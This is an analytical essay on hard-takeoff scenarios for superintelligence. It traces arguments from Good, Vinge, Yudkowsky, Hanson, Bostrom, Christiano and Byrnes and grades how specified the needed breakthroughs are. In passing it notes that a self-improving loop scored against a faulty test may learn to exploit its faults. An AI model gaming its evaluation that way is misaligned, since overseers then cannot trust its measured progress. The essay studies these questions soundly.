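# Hard-takeoff scenarios for superintelligence and their reliance on unspecified breakthroughs

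## What a hard takeoff is and where the idea comes from

A hard takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence that takes days, weeks or months, too little time for institutions to respond. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A soft takeoff is the same transition spread over years, with steadily stronger systems in use along the way. The difference matters mainly for safety, because in a soft takeoff people can find and correct faults in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. The French AI safety centre CeSIA warns that in a hard takeoff people may get only one chance.

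These terms are loosely defined. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets a high bar for superintelligence, requiring a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a soft takeoff as one that can last years or decades. Many writers also call a hard takeoff a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM" (an imitation of the sound of something suddenly expanding).

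### Speed, jumps and self-improvement

In the popular picture of a hard takeoff, a machine rewrites its own code and surpasses humanity overnight. This picture combines several properties that can occur separately, and a few more definitions help distinguish them.

A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend would have predicted. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps improve the next system. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term to the whole range from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use it more strictly, for a system that improves its own capacity to improve. They also distinguish weak from strong forms. Software that searches for better neural network designs inside a fixed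 framework counts as weak, and its returns diminish, while a strong form would improve the search method too. An intelligence explosion is accelerating growth in AI capability caused by recursive self-improvement.

Speed alone defines a hard takeoff. Discontinuities and self-improvement are two explanations of how one could happen, and neither guarantees it.

Growth can be fast and perfectly smooth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while the rise from 66 to 200, which also takes one year, changes all of society. The growth rate is constant, so effective IQ plotted on a logarithmic scale would form a straight line. The example also doesn't require the AI to do any of the research.

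A scenario in which capability jumps without self-improvement is just as easy to construct. Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, give the example of whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. A project that is 99 percent complete would presumably have far less than 99 percent of the brain's abilities, because the simulation does not work until the last parts are in place. Capability would jump when human engineers added those parts. The emulation might then stay at human level for decades, in which case there would have been a discontinuity but no takeoff.

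Self-improvement can also be slow. In the post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that is still improving itself but needs another fifty years to carry out the changes it has already planned. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a more everyday example, in which the feedback is real but too small to notice. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 percent of their working time, and the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast.

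### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces the more specific mechanism to the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1959 and named it in 1965.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how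 to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

The early steps are convincing, since a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task is by definition also better at designing machines. But "unquestionably" is much too strong. A superhuman designer may still find each improvement harder than the one before, in which case machine intelligence would keep rising but more slowly. Good also gave no rate or duration, so the passage doesn't establish a hard takeoff even if one accepts the explosion. When Chalmers rebuilt the argument with explicit premises, he allowed that the step from above-human AI to superintelligence could take decades, while remarking that "within years" would not be unreasonable.

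The passage also begins after the first ultraintelligent machine has been built. Good knew that building it was the hard part. He conceded in the abstract that designing one would require a better understanding of the brain, thought, or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons work together as a contribution to that understanding. He expected the first machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's systems. He declined to speculate about the machines after that, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

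Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, added the idea that the takeoff would be fast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, through AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology. The old rules would then stop applying, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Vinge thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He said he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or a day later.

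In a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky presented the speed of a takeoff as a matter of arithmetic. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the workers experience time. Once AIs of human ability do the work, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but perhaps far above human speed.

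The sum is correct, but it assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last, that factories keep pace with the thinking, and that human-level AI already exists. Chalmers (2010) considered software the bottleneck and thought nobody was close to the right algorithms. His reconstruction also separates machines that think faster (a "speed explosion") from machines that think better, a distinction the 1996 argument can seem to blur. Either could happen without the other. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete, and by *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he was writing about "seed AI", a system meant to improve its own ability to improve.

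### The 2008 debate, Bostrom and the split over suddenness

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the idea at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. They held a live debate in 2011, and an e-book of the exchange followed in 2013, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

*AI Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008) opens by summarizing his opponent's case. Under that argument, a machine can rewrite all of its own code, which people cannot do with their brains. Its growth may be slow at first but speeds up as it gets smarter, and a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, whatever its initial disadvantage. A single computer could therefore go from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky restated the case in his reply. He argued that evolution, and later the human brain, have so far stayed nearly fixed while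 the things they produced got better. An AI that redesigns itself would instead use each improvement to get better at making further ones. Its progress would be flat below some threshold and explosive, or "FOOM", above it.

*Hard Takeoff* illustrates the feedback with a bond. If an investor spends the interest, the total payout grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the investor reinvests it, growth is proportional to the current total, dy/dt = my, which gives the compound-interest curve y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate rapidly, and that a soft takeoff would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A commenter under the post objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast takeoffs from slow ones. This is true of the equation, since compound growth at 3 percent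 a year is very slow. But Yudkowsky did not rest his case on the equation. He doubted that any mathematics could predict the trajectory and said that he would stick to qualitative predictions.

Hanson preferred to reason from past changes in growth. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each sped up growth by a broadly similar factor, and he saw no sign that the changes Yudkowsky considered deepest had produced the biggest accelerations. He added that being able to change one's own design does not mean knowing how to improve it.

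Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the discussion a standard vocabulary. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These bands differ from other writers' hard and soft categories, so a three-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom but hard by the definition at the head of this section. As the guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the chapter, Bostrom expresses the rate of change in intelligence as optimization power (the effort going into making a system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the problem resists that effort). After a point he calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, the formula gives Yudkowsky's compound-interest curve again. Steeper growth requires recalcitrance to fall. Bostrom mentions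 several reasons it might be low, including cheap extra hardware and a last key insight that arrives when much else is ready. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely and that a slow one remained possible. *Superintelligence 6* doubts this conclusion, partly because a project would already have used the easy sources of improvement on its way to human level.

Since then the main dispute has been about how sudden a takeoff would be. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual one, with a prediction that could in principle be checked. He predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling now takes about 25 years. In Alexander's account, the reasoning is that when people can build something impressive, they could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and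 that version would already have mattered. Yudkowsky answered with the nuclear bomb, which had no slightly weaker forerunner. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so the two sides disagree mainly about how likely it is.

Martin and Eth summarised the public positions as they understood them in 2021:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
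| Discontinuity around human level without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks to months | Doubles over years or longer |

A takeoff that this literature calls "slow" can still be very fast. Hanson expects neither an explosion nor a jump, but in his scenario the economy doubles in weeks or months, far too quickly for a parliament or a regulator to keep up.

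The word "takeoff" has also come to be used more broadly. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues against fast takeoff because physical experiments take time that no amount of intelligence can remove, though he grants that purely digital work is much less constrained. But his chain of conditions begins with a superintelligent agent that already exists, so his argument concerns the step from superintelligence to power over the world. It could be entirely correct even if the earlier step, from human level to superintelligence, took a week.

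### Where AI stands in December 2026

Human-level research ability is no longer a remote possibility. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In October, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof behind a paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. But nobody has shown a self-improvement loop that keeps going by itself. Zhang and colleagues found in July 2026 that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly,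 and that even the most sophisticated still depend on outside benchmarks and on evaluation criteria that people designed.

So the starting point of a takeoff is now visible, at least for some kinds of research, and the debate is about what comes after it. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky granted that anyone who supposes a sudden leap in intelligence must explain what changed. He offered two candidates for the leap from apes to humans, self-reflection and motivation, but left the question open. The gradualist case also has a gap, because it relies on diminishing returns or bottlenecks at levels of ability that nobody has yet observed. It remains unclear what a takeoff scenario can establish if nobody has described the decisive discovery.

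## What makes a breakthrough unspecified

An unspecified breakthrough is a discovery on which a forecast depends but whose working the forecaster does not describe. Forecasters can leave out a little or nearly everything, so it helps to have a scale with four grades:

1. The forecaster can describe the mechanism and give reasons to think it would work, and only engineering remains.
2. The forecaster can say what the missing part must do, but not what would do it.
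3. The forecaster can say only that something of the kind is possible, because a real case exists.
4. The forecaster uses the word "breakthrough" for whatever would make the conclusion true.

A grade 1 breakthrough is specified. The other three are unspecified to a growing degree.

Grade 3 rests on an existence proof, a real case showing that something is possible without showing how to build it. The usual example is the human brain, which shows that ordinary matter can support human-level thought. This makes it hard to argue that human-level AI is physically impossible. But no brain is superintelligent, and evolution took millions of years to produce ours. The brain is therefore much weaker evidence that superintelligence is possible, and weaker still that a machine could go from human level to superintelligence in a week.

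The difference between grade 2 and grade 4 is whether a laboratory could test a candidate breakthrough before the predicted result arrived. If someone says that AI must perform a particular function, such as learning continuously without forgetting what it already knew, researchers can check whether a given system performs it. They would have nothing to look for if someone said that AI needs "one more big idea" and would accept only the idea that led to superintelligence.

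A good grade for specificity does not make a breakthrough likely, since a proposal with a complete mechanism can still fail its first test. A discovery that nobody can describe today may also happen as soon as next month.

### Unknown dates and unexplained machines

Not knowing when a breakthrough will happen is different from not knowing what it will be. Geologists understand how a fault builds up strain and slips, but they cannot predict the year of the next slip. Vinge, by contrast, put dates on greater-than-human intelligence but left open which technology would produce it.

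People also confuse an unspecified breakthrough with a working system that nobody understands. Engineers who train a large language model know the recipe and can repeat it, but they cannot fully explain how the finished network produces its answers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that people can grow machines smarter than themselves without understanding intelligence. That seems right, since people have already grown machines that outperform them at many tasks without that understanding.

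So the "mechanism" in grade 1 can be a procedure, such as "the same training with a hundred times the compute," even if nobody can explain why it works. A forecaster still needs a reason to think the procedure leads to superintelligence, and past results from the same procedure can supply part of that reason.

### Szilard's missing element

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street in September 1933, the year after James Chadwick discovered the neutron. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a short biography from the US Department of Energy, Szilard realised that a chain reaction, and therefore an atomic bomb, might be possible if some element released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed.

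Suppose each neutron leads, on average, to k neutrons in the next generation. After n generations, a single neutron has become kⁿ. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, eighty generations give 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard could therefore say exactly what the element had to do, but he did not know which element did it, or whether any did, which makes this a clear case of grade 2.

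Szilard first suspected beryllium because he thought one of its neutrons was hardly bound at all. A colleague recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that physicists did not yet know atomic masses accurately, and that the neutron appeared to be very loosely bound.

Szilard's 1934 patent application described a reactor with a heat exchanger and a turbine, but he had no workable fuel for it. In the application's main example, carbon absorbs a double neutron and releases a single one, and beryllium then absorbs the single neutron and releases a double one. Nobody had observed a double neutron, and such a chain would keep going without multiplying. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might release two separate neutrons for each one absorbed. That chain would multiply, but the reaction uses up energy. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium as elements that might release energy by breaking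 up, but he dropped the claim.

Szilard's attempts with beryllium and indium both failed, according to physics.info, and he found little support for a larger project. A physicist who read his patent in 1935 could reasonably have set it aside.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who were not looking for a chain reaction, found evidence that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and saw at once that the next question was whether the splitting released more neutrons. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the unknowns included the number of neutrons per fission and how readily each form of uranium would split or merely absorb a neutron. In March 1939 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that fission produced about two neutrons for each one it consumed. That summer Anderson, Fermi and Szilard concluded in *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium*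 (1939) that a suitable arrangement could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's team, with Szilard, achieved the first controlled one in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

The idea stayed at grade 2 for over five years and then reached grade 1 in about six months. Szilard's search had not found the element, but his earlier work let him see immediately what fission meant.

Proponents of a hard takeoff can fairly cite this as a case in which the missing discovery came suddenly and the consequences followed fast. But it is a selected case, remembered because uranium has the property Szilard needed. If no element had it, his reasoning in 1933 would have been just as good, but few people would know about it.

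He also had only about ninety elements to try, so enough failures would have counted heavily against the idea. There is no comparable list of possible AI algorithms, and a hundred failed designs don't show that the next one will fail.

### Drexler's assemblers

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. These machines would put reactive molecules exactly where a designer wants them, and so build almost anything with atomic precision, including more assemblers. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought they were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two.

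Smalley argued that an assembler would need tiny fingers to hold atoms in place. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the reaction space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that an assembler would move whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together, and that enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers.

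Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes and used it against Drexler. He argued that the enzymes we know work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had. When Smalley wrote, "Please tell us about this new chemistry," he was asking Drexler to move from grade 2 to grade 1.

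Drexler partly answered this by proposing that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, in place of solvents and random motion. He argued that keeping molecules apart until needed would prevent most side reactions. He could also describe individual steps, such as one in which a device inserts a carbon fragment into a strained molecule, twists it by 90 degrees to break one bond and pulls to break the other. Smalley didn't deny that some reactions of this kind might work, but he thought the list of reliable ones would be very short and that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction.

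His last step was weaker. He took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work, but Szilard had no working strategy in 1934 either, though chain reactions turned out to be possible. Drexler compared his studies to calculations about chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. How well this comparison works depends on the year. By 1940 physicists had measured the neutrons from uranium, whereas in 1934 they had only a description of what some element would need to do.

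A 2006 review by the US National Academies took neither side. It found that the reliability of molecular manufacturing systems was very hard to predict and that experiments should come next, as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. Researchers have since used a scanning tunnelling microscope to place two-carbon units at chosen sites on a silicon surface and to build short carbon chains step by step. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 overview, describes a small but growing set of repeatable operations and adds that they do not amount to an assembler.

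Some of Drexler's individual reactions are now at grade 1 or beyond it, while the self-copying factory is still at grade 2 after forty years. A forecast gets the grade of the least specified part it needs. This matters for takeoff scenarios because most of them combine well-understood parts with at least one that nobody can describe.

### The objection to takeoff scenarios

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is a good test case. Their answer is "Probably." They point out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts and differ visibly mainly in size, ours being three or four times larger, yet only humans went to the moon. They infer that intelligence probably has at least one threshold beyond which a small improvement has huge effects, but say nobody knows where the thresholds are. Perhaps a model three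 or four times larger would be enough, or perhaps AI needs a different architecture and a decade of research. They write that any of a dozen factors might be the missing piece, and that "once an AI lab figures out that last puzzle piece", its AI might take off.

Critics have focused on the puzzle piece. They object that the authors admit nobody understands intelligence and that AI still lacks something, yet insist that superintelligence is coming. These are three separate complaints, and some are stronger than others.

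One complaint is that the step explains nothing. The geneticist Preston Estep makes this point with a Sidney Harris cartoon in which the words "then a miracle occurs" interrupt the equations on a blackboard, and a colleague asks for more detail in step two. The complaint is decisive against grade 4, where saying that "a breakthrough" would make capability jump only renames the jump. It is much weaker against grade 2, because a neutron count above one explains an explosion even if nobody has found the element.

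The puzzle-piece passage is mostly grade 3. Its main evidence is the existence proof from human evolution. It also mentions functions that today's AI may lack, such as long-term memory and continuous learning. These would be grade 2 if one of them were shown to be the decisive piece. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a more definite version of the same idea, a "simple core" of intelligence.

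The supplement also uses nuclear fission as an analogy. Adding a little uranium can raise the average number of neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above it, so a reaction that would have died out grows rapidly instead. This shows that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect, but it isn't evidence that AI has a similar threshold. Physicists could measure the neutron count and knew that the threshold was one, while nobody has identified the corresponding quantity in AI, let alone its critical value.

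An argument is circular if it assumes what it sets out to prove, as when someone says that superintelligent AI will solve whatever problems stand in the way of building superintelligent AI. Recursive self-improvement is a loop of causes, which doesn't by itself make the argument for it circular, though critics often object that it has smart machines coming from smart machines. A nuclear chain reaction is a similar loop, in which neutrons produce more neutrons once there is a first neutron and a suitable element. A self-improvement argument avoids circularity if its first step uses only abilities for which there is independent evidence, and if it gives a reason to think that each round produces enough gain to keep the loop going. The first condition is much easier to meet now that AI does real research work, but whether the second can be met is still disputed.

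The remaining complaint is that no evidence could count against such a scenario. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's whole case, and argues that their book lacks the evidence its title would lead one to expect. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, and they open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. The problem is easy to see with the puzzle piece. If a laboratory builds a much larger model and its capabilities don't jump, a believer can say that the last piece is still missing, and can say the same after the next model.

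Defenders have replied that falsifiability concerns a pair of theories. If believers and sceptics expect the same events until the day of the takeoff, an uneventful year supports neither side. This is a fair reply to sceptics who treat each quiet year as a refutation, but it helps only claims that rule something out, such as "a jump will come before models reach a hundred times today's compute". No outcome would contradict the claim that "a jump could come at any time", so its defenders should not treat new AI results as confirming it. The same applies to sceptics who say only that some obstacle will turn up.

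### "If anyone builds it"

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the demand for a mechanism by pointing out that their main claim is conditional. *Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay critical of their book, quotes the full thesis, which is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone will die. This does not assert that anyone will build one, just as an engineer can show that a town will flood if a dam fails without predicting that the dam will fail or saying how. It would also be odd to expect a book that argues against building superintelligence to explain how to build it.

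This reply works against the complaint that the authors never explain how to build superintelligence. They also say that the outcome doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff, so their central claim would hold even if every argument for a sudden jump failed. To reject the conditional, critics have to argue that people could build a superintelligence by such methods and survive.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also makes unconditional claims. It says that people will "predictably" develop superintelligent AI at some point, and that ten years would not be much time to prepare. The conditional in the title doesn't support these claims, because they are about whether and when superintelligence will be built. The book's story about an AI called Sable doesn't support them either, because it begins with a powerful system already running.

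Policy claims need more than the conditional as well. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to research aimed at superintelligence. Let p be the probability that someone would otherwise build it in the period the halt covers, q the probability of catastrophe if they do, r the share of that risk the halt would remove, L the loss in a catastrophe and C the cost of the halt. On a simple expected-value comparison, the halt is worthwhile if

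p × q × r × L > C.

The conditional thesis concerns only q. If L is human extinction, even a small p may be enough, so the authors do not need to show that superintelligence is near or certain. They do need some estimate of p, though, and to argue for halting now instead of in fifteen years, they must also estimate how p changes with time. The puzzle piece matters to their argument here. They say in the supplement that the possibility of a fast takeoff is a reason to act soon, because there may be little warning. An existence proof can support the claim that a fast takeoff is possible, but how much a government should give up to guard against one depends on how likely it is.

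The thesis is also limited to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". It clearly covers a breakthrough that modestly extends today's methods, but it may not cover a wholly new approach based on a much better understanding of intelligence. The less we know about the breakthrough, the less we can infer from the thesis about what would happen afterward.

### The routes in DeepMind's paper

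The objection has so far concerned two authors with a strong thesis. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by a group mostly from Google DeepMind, is more cautious. It defines AGI as having roughly the abilities of a median human. It defines superintelligence as reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, perhaps in a tenth of the time. The paper describes four routes by which AGI might lead to superintelligence and does not predict a hard takeoff on any of them.

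The grades below follow from what they say is known and unknown about each route.

| Route | What they can describe | What remains open | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute, data and larger models | A working recipe and past trends | Whether scale is enough, and how long it can continue | 1 for bigger systems, 2 for superintelligence |
| A new paradigm | Desired properties and a few candidates | Which approach would work, and what it could do | 2 for extensions of current methods, 3 or 4 for a true shift |
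| Groups of AI agents | Copying, parallel work and division of labour | Which tasks benefit, and how to organise the group | 2 |
| Recursive self-improvement | Several loops, some already in weak use | Whether the gains build up or fade | 1 for partial loops, 2 for one that sustains itself |

Scaling is the only route with past data to extrapolate from. Performance has often improved predictably with model size, data and compute. But Genewein and colleagues think that improving an individual system will in practice also take new ideas, because simply searching harder soon takes too much compute. They report a fairly broad consensus that today's basic recipe is not enough even for human-level AGI. Scaling therefore drops to grade 2 if the end point is a single superintelligent model.

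One possible path to superintelligence needs no cleverer individual system. Once someone has built a human-level system, more compute can run millions of copies of it at higher speed, and it is hard to deny that this would be a step towards superintelligence. Human organisations show that groups can do what no member can do alone, and computers can copy a trained system almost instantly. However, people in organisations have different skills and experience, and nobody yet knows how much a million near-identical copies would gain from working together, or on which kinds of problems.

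Genewein and colleagues separate extensions of current methods from true paradigm shifts, which forecasters often treat as the same thing. The extensions include continual learning, much longer working memory and better internal models of the world. Large research communities are working on these, and each has a function that people can test. A true paradigm shift would be a completely new architecture or way of training, with analog computing and brain-like chips as possibilities. Genewein and colleagues call the effects of such shifts "near impossible" to predict. Learning from far less data is a grade 3 hope, because the brain shows that this is possible. "The paradigm that gets us to superintelligence" would be grade 4 if a forecast relied on it. Genewein and colleagues don't rely on it, since they list a paradigm shift only as a possible route and say that forecasts beyond it would be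 nearly empty. They add that people should not dismiss the route merely because they can't forecast it.

Recursive self-improvement is better specified than its critics tend to admit. AI can write better code and designs for its successors and generate data to train them, and groups of agents can specialise and put the resources they save into further improvement. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero improved by generating its own training data. It searched for good moves, trained itself on the results and then searched better, while its basic design stayed the same. General self-improvement lacks a reliable way to score progress. A game has a winner, but nobody has a practical test of general ability beyond human level, and a loop that optimises against a faulty test may learn to exploit the faults. The paper lists this as one of the most plausible barriers. A solution would have a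 clear function but no known mechanism, so it belongs in grade 2. The other large unknown is how much improvement each round yields, which is a quantity to measure and may not require any discovery.

The scale also applies to reasons for expecting a slow takeoff. "Something will get in the way" is grade 4 scepticism. Genewein and colleagues do better by listing seven possible bottlenecks, each with factors that might counter it. One is that research gets harder as a field matures. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But they also estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it would take about 15 months to run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost. They conclude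 that this bottleneck may be minor, although the calculation covers only thinking and not the time experiments take.

Another bottleneck on the list is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot form fundamentally new ones. The authors give the example of a model trained on just as much text as today's models, but limited to science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model would reason its way to general relativity. Whether or not they are right, this obstacle is specified. It is the supposed lack of a particular ability, and researchers can test for that ability by training a system on older science and checking whether it arrives at a concept absent from its data.

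## The argument that one missing insight would bring superintelligence suddenly

Some proponents of a hard takeoff think that AI research lacks one central idea, and that whoever finds it will have superintelligence soon afterwards. This is a more definite form of Yudkowsky and Soares's puzzle piece. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A compact principle of general intelligence exists.
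2. Current AI lacks it.
3. Once someone finds it, superintelligence needs little further work or compute.
4. Therefore the discovery would make capability jump.

The conclusion more or less follows if the premises are true. But premise 3 combines two claims, that the finished principle would lead to superhuman ability without years of engineering and that unfinished versions would be nearly useless. If unfinished versions were useful, capability would climb while researchers were still working out the principle.

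Bostrom treats all this as a possibility. He wrote that if one key insight eludes programmers for a long time, AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level" when they find it. He did not claim that only one insight is missing, and he thought it was hard to predict how difficult improving the first human-level AI would be.

Yudkowsky is more committed to the argument. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion of Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he argued that evolution produced a core of intelligence while selecting for better handaxes and for outwitting rivals, and that the same core later proved good enough to build spaceships. He thought the AI of 2021 mostly memorised shallow patterns. Byrnes (2025) defends the whole argument in *Foom & Doom 1* and gives numbers.

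| | A compact principle exists | Current AI lacks it | Little work or compute remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Possible | Possible | Possible, if nothing else is missing |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes in 2021, left open in 2025 | Likely, with self-improvement doing part of the work |
| Byrnes | Yes | Yes | Yes, even without self-improvement |

### Byrnes's numbers

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new paradigm that works like the brain. He thinks developers of large language models are making up for the lack of a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

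He guesses that researchers would need 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the new paradigm's first impressive result to superintelligence. He estimates that the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence. He expects the step to take two calendar years or less, and doesn't rule out that a single training run could complete it. He counts from a point when the new paradigm still looks irrelevant, so going from human level to superintelligence would take only part of that time.

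Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI and to run it at human speed. He doesn't defend this figure in the post and refers readers to an earlier one, but it roughly fits his other figures. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations that year, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². He also expects researchers to use around ten H100 data-centre chips and finish a run in a couple of weeks. Ten such chips, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, could do at most 1.2 × 10²² operations in two weeks. The two totals are close, but this only shows that his guesses are consistent with each other.

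This argument doesn't need recursive self-improvement. In terms of Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty, people who expect language models to take off think difficulty will rise steeply but effort will rise even faster, while Byrnes thinks difficulty will be low once researchers have the right paradigm. AI that does AI research would then shorten an already short period. He adds that an AI good enough to outdo human researchers must already have the core, so the controversial step will already have happened by then.

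Byrnes's core is at grade 2 on the scale of specificity above. He can't say how it works, but he says one can be found in the human cortex, and any candidate theory can be tested by simulation. With a correct and complete theory, researchers could build a simulation that does what the cortex does. Dozens of theories exist, but so far they have produced only toy simulations.

### What brains show about a compact principle

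Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. He says it has about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each and runs a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. If he is right, the same algorithm produces vision, language and planning, and one learning method is enough for general intelligence.

The cortex is only "more or less uniform", however. Visual cortex has a thick input layer that motor cortex largely lacks, and Byrnes notes that the cortex works together with the thalamus, the basal ganglia and other structures. Bostrom drew nearly the opposite lesson from neurological cases in which people can't recognise a simple tune but otherwise think normally. He took them as evidence that human talents need specialised circuits as well as general processing power. Superintelligence would still be possible, since a machine could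 have circuits that we lack, but its designers would have to build many things that no single discovery would provide.

Byrnes also argues, for readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform, that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes for the whole body. This limits the length of the inborn design but still leaves room for thousands of separate tricks.

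The genome also describes the brain before it has learned anything, and by that standard language models are compact too. The numbers they learn in training take up a lot of space, but the training procedure is short. A commenter who replied to Byrnes estimated that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but pointed out that it still took many years of research to get from that core to today's systems.

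Yudkowsky and Soares infer a threshold from the comparison with chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky also uses it to argue that the decisive change was small. He says that chimps have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of our effect on the environment. Natural selection works by adding genes, and few genes separate the two species, so he concludes that a few changes opened up many new abilities at once.

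Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for making chimps useful. The ability to do science came as a side effect, so it could appear abruptly. Engineers try to make AI useful from the start and should adopt any helpful change as soon as they can, so its usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky considers this an argument from ignorance. He says it gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution, but no reason to think the result will be smooth.

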